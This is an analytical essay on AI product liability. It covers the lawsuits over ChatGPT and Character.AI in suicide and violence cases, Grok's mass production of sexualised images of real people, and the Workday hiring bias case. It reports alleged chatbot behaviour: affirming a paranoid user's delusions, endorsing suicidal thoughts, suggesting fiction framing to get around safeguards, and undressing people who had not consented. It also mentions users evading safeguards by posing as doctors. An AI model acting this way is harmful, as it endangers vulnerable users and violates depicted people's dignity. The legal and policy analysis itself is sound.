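General Motors once argued, much as OpenAI has, that it did not have to design cars to be safe in a collision because collisions are not a car's intended use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected this argument because collisions are a predictable result of ordinary driving. Carmakers also fit seat belts knowing that some drivers will run red lights, even though doing so is forbidden.

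Developers can also predict that some users will talk to a chatbot about suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI published the figure after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew beforehand, but OpenAI had the conversations and could have counted them earlier. One of its researchers had tested how its technology handled questions about suicide in 2020.

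A ban on such use takes almost no effort to write and prevents very little if nobody enforces it, so it hardly affects Hand's comparison of burden and risk. For example, the rules required parental consent, but ChatGPT did not check whether a teenager had it. If OpenAI had asked for proof and Adam had forged it, the company would have had a much better argument.

The effort a user makes to get around safeguards should also count. A man might spend an evening posing as a doctor and splitting his question into harmless-looking pieces until the chatbot gives an answer it had refused to give. The developer has to make this reasonably difficult but cannot make it impossible. A teenager who writes how he feels has not bypassed any safeguard. Adam's case probably lies between these two. His parents acknowledge that he sometimes told ChatGPT he was writing fiction, but they allege that ChatGPT had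 suggested this as a way around its safeguards.

Terms of use have other weaknesses as a defence. Minors can generally cancel contracts, and Garcia disowned any that her son had made with Character.AI. People who never used the product have not agreed to its terms. In California, a jury can divide the blame between the parties, so a user's breach of the terms might reduce the compensation without defeating the claim.

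No jury appears to have heard *Raine* yet. In February 2026 the California court combined it with other cases against OpenAI, twelve in all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

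### Lyons: one set of conversations, two deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a mentally ill man in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. According to the lawsuits, it told him that he was not crazy, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was among his enemies.

The estate of Soelberg's mother sued OpenAI in a California state court in December 2025. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's own estate, sued separately in federal court on 29 December. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause her case, arguing that the state case covered the same ground. He refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). He also accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied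 to ChatGPT*.

Seeborg ruled only on procedure, but his reasons are relevant to foresight. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about. The risk that a deluded user will hurt himself may not be the same as the risk that he will hurt somebody else. A company might have studied self-harm for years, as OpenAI had, without ever testing whether its chatbot would agree that a user's mother was plotting against him. If so, Soelberg's estate may have a stronger failure-to-warn claim than his mother's estate, although she had never agreed to anything and had no conversation to end.

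One could object that this distinction is too fine. Both deaths followed from the same alleged defect, that ChatGPT confirmed a paranoid man's beliefs, and a developer could test for it without predicting who would get hurt. The distinction makes more sense for warnings, because Adams would not have learned of her own danger from a warning to users about self-harm.

### Could OpenAI have known, and whom should it have told?

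A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT helped the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, plan the attack by answering his questions. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company in April, according to CyberScoop. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued in August.

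OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi argues in her complaint, quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), that OpenAI "should have realized" where the combination of the gunman's questions was leading. She has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

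A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, supports OpenAI on the first point. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack, and software detects 99% of those 50 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 500,000 people, of whom about 50 are dangerous. If OpenAI reported them all, the police would visit 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, and many users would stop confiding in ChatGPT about anything.

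But human reviewers could narrow the list, and OpenAI had options other than warning the police. Part of Joshi's case is that ChatGPT provided useful information for the attack. A chatbot can stop answering when the questions in one conversation start to look like a plan. This requires no report to anyone, and a mistaken refusal does much less harm than a mistaken report. The lack of a duty to warn would therefore not rebut the complaint that the product was badly designed.

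The duty to warn matters more in the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police about her activities months earlier but did not. OpenAI had already partly solved the problem of picking out one user from hundreds of millions, since people there had looked at this one and discussed what to do. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who sued in September call this a "conscious decision" not to warn.

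American law does not usually require people to warn strangers about a danger posed by someone else. The famous exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI first argued for moving the cases to Canada because most of the witnesses are there. In December 2026 OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss them, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI counted more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations of professional help in the shooter's conversations.

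OpenAI is right that it differs from a therapist. A therapist knows the patient's name and history, is trained to judge how serious a threat is, and sees a few dozen people rather than hundreds of millions. But the law put the duty on therapists because of what they learn in confidence and can act on, and the 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI had learned a good deal. A narrow duty might apply only after a human reviewer has concluded that a user is seriously threatening other people. A company could escape that duty by employing fewer reviewers, so it would have to come with some obligation to look for such threats.

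Some people want legislators rather than juries to create such a duty. Marple, a former OpenAI employee, told Michigan Public (2026) that mandatory reporting laws are needed to prevent similar tragedies.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

All of these companies have argued, in some form, that they could not have foreseen what happened. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that the law gives them a reason not to learn what harms their systems could cause. Ordinary people cannot foresee how an AI system will go wrong, because they expect it to behave like a person, and developers train it to sound like one. Developers could foresee much more if they spent time and money on testing, but testing creates a record of what they knew, which a plaintiff can later use in court. As a result, developers are best able to foresee the harm but have the least incentive to do so.

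Foreseeability developed as a legal idea for human conduct, which other humans can judge by common sense. Rane quotes a 1931 treatise in which an ordinary reasonable man uses knowledge, hunches and instincts to foresee what is likely to happen. Nobody has such instincts about a language model, so she wants courts to focus on what each party knew, or could have found out with proper diligence, about the particular system. She mentions the trial over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, where the jury was not persuaded by the company's argument that the driver should have been paying attention.

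Rane turns this into a set of presumptions, starting assumptions that the other side can rebut. Regulators would presume that people will mistake AI systems for something human, and that developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that have a significant possibility of harming someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its model's behaviour, having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses, releasing data and code that others can check, and reviewing each new use of a model that has already passed.

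Under such a rule, Character Technologies would have had to produce independent tests of how its characters treat unhappy teenagers, instead of waiting for Garcia to discover what it knew. A company with no tests would lose the argument about foreseeability, so it would no longer benefit from not testing.

The presumption against using AI where it might do significant harm goes too far, though. It would cover much of medicine, where doing without AI can also kill people. The call for representative testing is more sensible, but such testing could miss rare failures. If one conversation in a million ends in disaster, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none. Testers would need to look for the dangerous cases deliberately, for example by simulating months of conversation with a suicidal user.

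### Will liability make chatbots worse?

Goldman, who criticised Conway's order, also told Michigan Public that it is often unclear what causes somebody to commit an atrocity, and that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. The easiest way for a developer to respond to a lawsuit about suicide is to make its chatbot end every conversation that mentions it. Some users have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning, and ending the conversation may do them more harm than occasionally handling the subject badly.

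Courts are badly placed to notice when a chatbot prevents a suicide. The family of someone who died can sue, but someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to. Jurors therefore see detailed evidence of the harms and little of the benefits. Nobody knows how the two compare, because a fair comparison would require following thousands of distressed people, some with access to a chatbot and some without.

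This is a reason to be careful about which failures lead to liability. It doesn't justify immunity for developers, because several of the alleged defects have no obvious benefit for users. A suicidal teenager gains nothing when a chatbot character insists it is a real person or claims to be a licensed therapist.

Free-speech law limits the remedies too. Goldman wrote in 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online. About a month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court weakened this argument in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* by upholding a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The decision concerned sexual material unsuitable for children, so it does not settle whether a state may require age checks on companion apps.

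### Companion-chatbot laws and a statutory duty of care

California regulated companion chatbots before its courts reached a verdict. Its law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

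The law makes some of these cases easier to argue, because a plaintiff can point to a missing procedure instead of debating what a reasonable company would have done. The law might not have saved Adam Raine, who, according to OpenAI, was referred to help more than a hundred times. Its extra protections for minors also depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Another California law, AB 316, which took effect the same day, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

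In 2025 California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or posing certain other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a ban. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot can produce almost any sentence, and a developer cannot prove that it will never produce a harmful one. A workable standard has to allow for some remaining risk, as negligence law does by requiring only reasonable care.

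Proposals in Congress come closer to this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a duty of care that would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Judging by the summary, this would help a family like the Raines, but because the duty is to users, it is unclear whether Suzanne Adams or Tiru Chabba would have any claim.

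## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X, so one company trained the model, offered the tool and published the pictures. Unlike the teenagers who confided in chatbots, the victims could be harmed without having used Grok.

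### From Spicy Mode to the January restrictions

Grok gained an image generator in August 2024. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it produced violent, explicit and non-consensual sexual pictures from the start. TechSpot reports that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material in August 2025. According to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026), Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company then opened image generation and editing to all users in December.

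On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it. Both the requests to Grok's account on X and the altered pictures it posted in reply were public. Musk probably helped to start the craze, but the requests had begun a few days earlier and the editing tool was new, so we can't tell how much of the increase he caused.

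Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" by 3 January. A chatbot can produce such an apology on request, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI's engineers knew.

X made its first real change on 8 January, when it limited image creation on the site to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Futurism, citing Wired, noted that Grok's web version still made graphic images of real people for free. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on the site to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rule did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people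 could still make sexual content in private.

Reuters reported in early February that nine of its reporters had privately tested Grok with photographs of themselves or colleagues fully clothed. Grok kept producing sexualised versions even after the reporters warned it that the person had not consented (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI images still on the platform. The restrictions therefore stopped most of the public posting of these images but did much less to stop people making them in private.

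### How many images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about three million images. CCDH judged that 101 images in the sample showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

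Sampling error has little effect on the larger estimate. A random sample of this size should be within about 0.7 percentage points of the true share, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every picture correctly.

The definition of a sexualised image is a much larger source of doubt. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so if a woman asked Grok to brighten a beach photograph of herself in a swimsuit, the result would be counted. The news digest Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented. Three million is an estimate of all sexualised images, and nobody has published a good count of the non-consensual ones.

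Conger and colleagues instead ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately low estimate was that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Subtracting this from CCDH's figure would not give the number of men and children, because the two teams defined "sexualised" differently. A count by a second team is valuable because CCDH is an old opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X and lost in the first court.

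Even if only one in ten of those 1.8 million pictures showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would have published 180,000 such pictures in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because videos take more work to make than pictures.

### Why privacy is only part of the wrong

Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* also lists politicians and, reportedly, minors among those targeted. Some users had Grok depict women in bikinis decorated with swastikas, and Futurism reports that one of these women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

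Privacy explains only part of what was wrong, because a fake picture reveals no secret about the woman's body, and she had often posted the original photograph herself. The picture also sexually humiliates her in front of people who know her, and it can appear directly under her own post. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans tools for making such images, describes them as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, said that the apps overwhelmingly affect women.

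This is also unjust, because women who know that any photograph of them may be edited to undress them have much more reason than men to post fewer pictures. A local politician who stops posting pictures of her campaign loses some of her public voice, while her male opponent carries on as before. The effect resembles disparate impact, since Grok would undress a man as readily as a woman but users mostly chose women. Discrimination law rarely covers this kind of harm, because it mainly governs employers, landlords and others who make decisions about people. A developer who relied on an ordinary fairness test could also miss the harm, because Grok would pass if it edited pictures of men and women equally well.

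### What xAI could have known

This kind of misuse was already known. In 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes of women from clothed photographs, withdrew it within days of the first press reports because he thought people were too likely to misuse it. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI. British law had required X since March 2025 to assess the risk of intimate image abuse on its service.

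xAI also had evidence about its own product. By mid-2025 there were reports that people on X were using Grok to make sexual images of women and girls, according to Lawfare. That September, twelve xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across large amounts of explicit content while training Grok, including requests for sexual images of children, as recounted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025).

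*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI embraced sexual material and ignored internal warnings. According to heise online's *Media report* on the investigation, safety staff at X repeatedly told management, in meetings and in writing, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three members, while competitors employed several dozen people on such work. These accounts come from insiders, and no court has tested them. If they are right, people inside the business foresaw almost exactly the misuse that followed.

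EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

A test before release would have taken little effort. A few employees could have volunteered photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress them, roughly as Reuters reporters did after the scandal broke.

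### What the safeguards would have cost

xAI had several precautions to choose from, and each would have inconvenienced somebody with a legitimate purpose.

| Precaution | What it does | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to change the clothing in photographs of people | Stops most of the requests seen in January | No virtual fitting rooms or costume edits |
| Check each finished image for nudity and sexual poses | Catches explicit results however the user words the request | Some wrongly blocked beach photographs, medical pictures and art |
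| Send the result privately instead of posting it | Prevents instant public humiliation and makes copycats less likely | One more step to share a harmless picture |
| Limit editing to paying users | Deters casual abuse and makes abusers easier to identify | People who can't pay lose the tool |

Because an AI model cannot reliably tell a real woman from a photorealistic invented one, the first precaution would also require it to refuse a designer who wants to dress an imaginary fashion model. An output check is more precise. If it wrongly blocked 2% of innocent pictures, that would be at most about 6,200 in nine days at the rate Grok was producing images before the surge, and those users could try again. This seems a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of stopping even half of 1.8 million sexualised images. Private delivery would have inconvenienced users even less, but it would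 not have stopped Grok from making the images.

Virginia argues in its lawsuit that most major AI developers had designed their products so that people could not make sexualised images with them. As a party to the lawsuit, Virginia has an interest in saying so, and a test giving the same hundred requests to every leading image tool in December 2025 would be better evidence. But there are clear examples of caution, such as OpenAI's decision in 2022 to stop users of its image generator DALL·E 2 from editing any photograph with a realistic face, even to retouch a family portrait, for several months while it improved its filters.

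xAI's own conduct is even better evidence of what was feasible. Within about two weeks of the surge, the company had got Grok to ignore most requests for bikinis on X. It could presumably have done the same in December, and it could have extended the rule to its app.

Virginia also alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. These instructions are reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions, because adults often call each other girls and needless suspicion annoys users. But a wrong guess about age or intent does far more harm than a refusal when the tool can undress people in photographs.

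### xAI's case against its users

In January a spokesperson for X told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". In July xAI, now a subsidiary of SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company was itself facing lawsuits that argued that it was responsible. In November xAI said that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the authorities should prosecute them.

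xAI is right that these users did wrong, and some of them committed serious crimes. But the comparison with uploading doesn't work. Someone who uploads an illegal picture brings a finished picture. The people who used Grok brought a photograph of a clothed woman and a short request, and xAI's model produced everything that made the result abusive. Grok's account then published it. If a man asks a photographic studio for a fake nude of his colleague, he is to blame, but so is the studio that makes it and hangs it in the window.

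The company has a better argument about users who worked hard to get around its safeguards, since no filter can anticipate every trick. Virginia replies that people traded such tricks openly and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. Users also made many of the January images without any tricks. A rule against misuse is a weak defence when the product readily does what the rule forbids, and the same applies to OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use in the *Raine* case.

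Suing users is also a weak deterrent, because it comes after the harm and proceeds one person at a time. Limiting the tool to paying customers makes offenders easier to find, but according to Virginia's complaint, the change "simply made that generation profitable". X had other reasons to welcome the traffic. Its head of product wrote on 6 January, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. By March, French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report linked by Vergnolle.

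### Slow regulators

Malaysia and Indonesia reacted fastest, temporarily banning Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Three weeks later it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The British law covers services on which users may encounter one another's content, so Ofcom could pursue the images on X but not xAI, which had built the model.

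On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered that some accounts without an age check could see pornography on X, but this problem was unrelated to the Grok reports and X had fixed it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but after nine months it had not issued even a provisional finding. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December either. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms must include integrated chatbots in their risk reports.

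Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the profits from them. It accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, including in X's announcement of the January restrictions. Misrepresentation is easier to prove than carelessness, because a court can compare what X announced with what Grok still did. But it is an odd standard for foresight, because a company that promised no safeguards could defend itself against this charge more easily than one that promised them and fell short.

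Vergnolle also cites private lawsuits against xAI. One accuses the company of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", and another alleges that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

### Europe bans the tools

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

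The ban also applies to general-purpose tools such as Grok. Under the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a provider may not market a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Competitors' practices therefore become part of the legal test, and a company whose rivals all block such requests will struggle to argue that blocking them is unreasonable. An organisation that uses an AI system to make the images also breaks the law, but this does not excuse the provider.

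Many of the January pictures would probably fall outside this ban. It covers realistic depictions of genitals, bare breasts or buttocks, and explicit sexual activity, but excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these. If Grok puts a woman in a bikini against her will, the ban may not cover the picture, however humiliating she finds it. The narrow definition protects swimwear shops and virtual fitting rooms, and lawmakers may have feared that a broader one would interfere too much with free expression.

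The ban is also difficult to enforce. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. These sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague gave ten sites a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so pressure on large AI companies alone will not close such sites. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services.

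The test could not show that the sites broke the law, because it used an invented woman, who could not refuse consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators let testers use photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.

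## Workday and discrimination by hiring software

A job applicant who gets a rejection email can't tell whether hiring software or a recruiter was responsible. The most important American lawsuit about such software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday's customers use its software to collect and sort job applications. In 2024 they received more than 356 million applications through it and made over 27 million offers, according to testimony described in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

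### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

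The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of these rejections. Hewlett Packard rejected Mobley for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected by 1:50. Many applications also required personality tests, and he argues that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on them. His résumé did not state his race or age, but software could infer them from its mention of Morehouse and a 1995 graduation date.

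A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but an employer might have told the computer to reject anyone without a particular licence. The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2024 figures, about 7.6% of applications led to an offer. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance, independently of the rest, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. Among a million people who each applied 100 times with the same odds, about 370 would get no offer, and they would be more likely than most to sue.

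### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that a software vendor was none of these. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But she held that it could be an employer's agent if the employer had delegated to it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as deciding whom to reject. In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had argued that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

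At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would therefore be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

Lin also limited this liability. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. It is harder to say whether the maker of a general-purpose chatbot is an agent. A manager who pastes 200 résumés into ChatGPT and asks for the best ten has delegated the same task, but OpenAI may not know about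 it.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but being aware of a bad effect is not the same as intending it. She let the disparate impact claims continue. For these, a plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. A developer cannot defend itself by saying that it did not foresee the disparity, so this kind of liability resembles strict product liability more than negligence.

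### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), plaintiffs at this stage need little more than plausible allegations that they were all subject to the same policy, and the only consequence of approval is that other applicants receive notice of the case.

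One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin pointed out that Workday's own website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday also warned that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the large number of alleged victims was no reason not to inform them.

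In July 2025 the judge added applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored or screened to the case, and that December she approved a plan for notifying applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, reports that applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join and that more than 15,000 did.

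Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported, but dismissed some claims under California law and one woman's disability claim because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Three weeks later, the plaintiffs responded by alleging that the tools took account of employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which are common among people who have had cancer or asthma.

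Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to it in this case. At a hearing, Lin called this "odd" because a California company that was not subject to California law might instead be subject to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June she ruled that Workday must face the disability claim and the California claims (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

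On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to decertify the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years into the case, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It told Fortune (2025) that they "do not make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that the AI only compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants. It also said the tools "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics" and mentioned two outside accreditations for its commitment to responsible AI.

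Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the November filings, which add more specific arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The proposed classes would cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so Workday argues that a court could only decide job by job whether it had acted as an agent.

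Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The expert also did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday contains no ages. Workday also says the plaintiffs described being rejected or hearing nothing both at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

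Some of these arguments are strong. If people over 40 do equally badly whether or not the AI is on, the AI is probably not the cause. But employers reject most applications either way, so identical outcomes for a few plaintiffs are weak evidence. A better test would compare the age gap in interview rates at employers that have the feature on with the gap at employers that have it off. Suppose 12% of younger applicants and 11% of older ones get an interview where the feature is off, and 12% and 8% do where it is on. There would be good reason to suspect the feature, even though both sets of employers rejected most applicants of every age.

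The plaintiffs also have trouble specifying what they are suing over. The law firm Seyfarth complains in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that Lin mostly wrote about an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. A ranking of past applicants and a skills rating could have quite different effects, so showing that one does not discriminate would not show the same of the other.

The statement that the tools do not identify race, age or disability is a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination, but not against one of disparate impact. A tool that is not given applicants' ages can still score someone lower for having graduated in 1995. A company that does not collect ages also cannot easily check whether its tool does this. Lin suggested estimating ages from graduation years for the notices, and Workday could use the same method to test its software.

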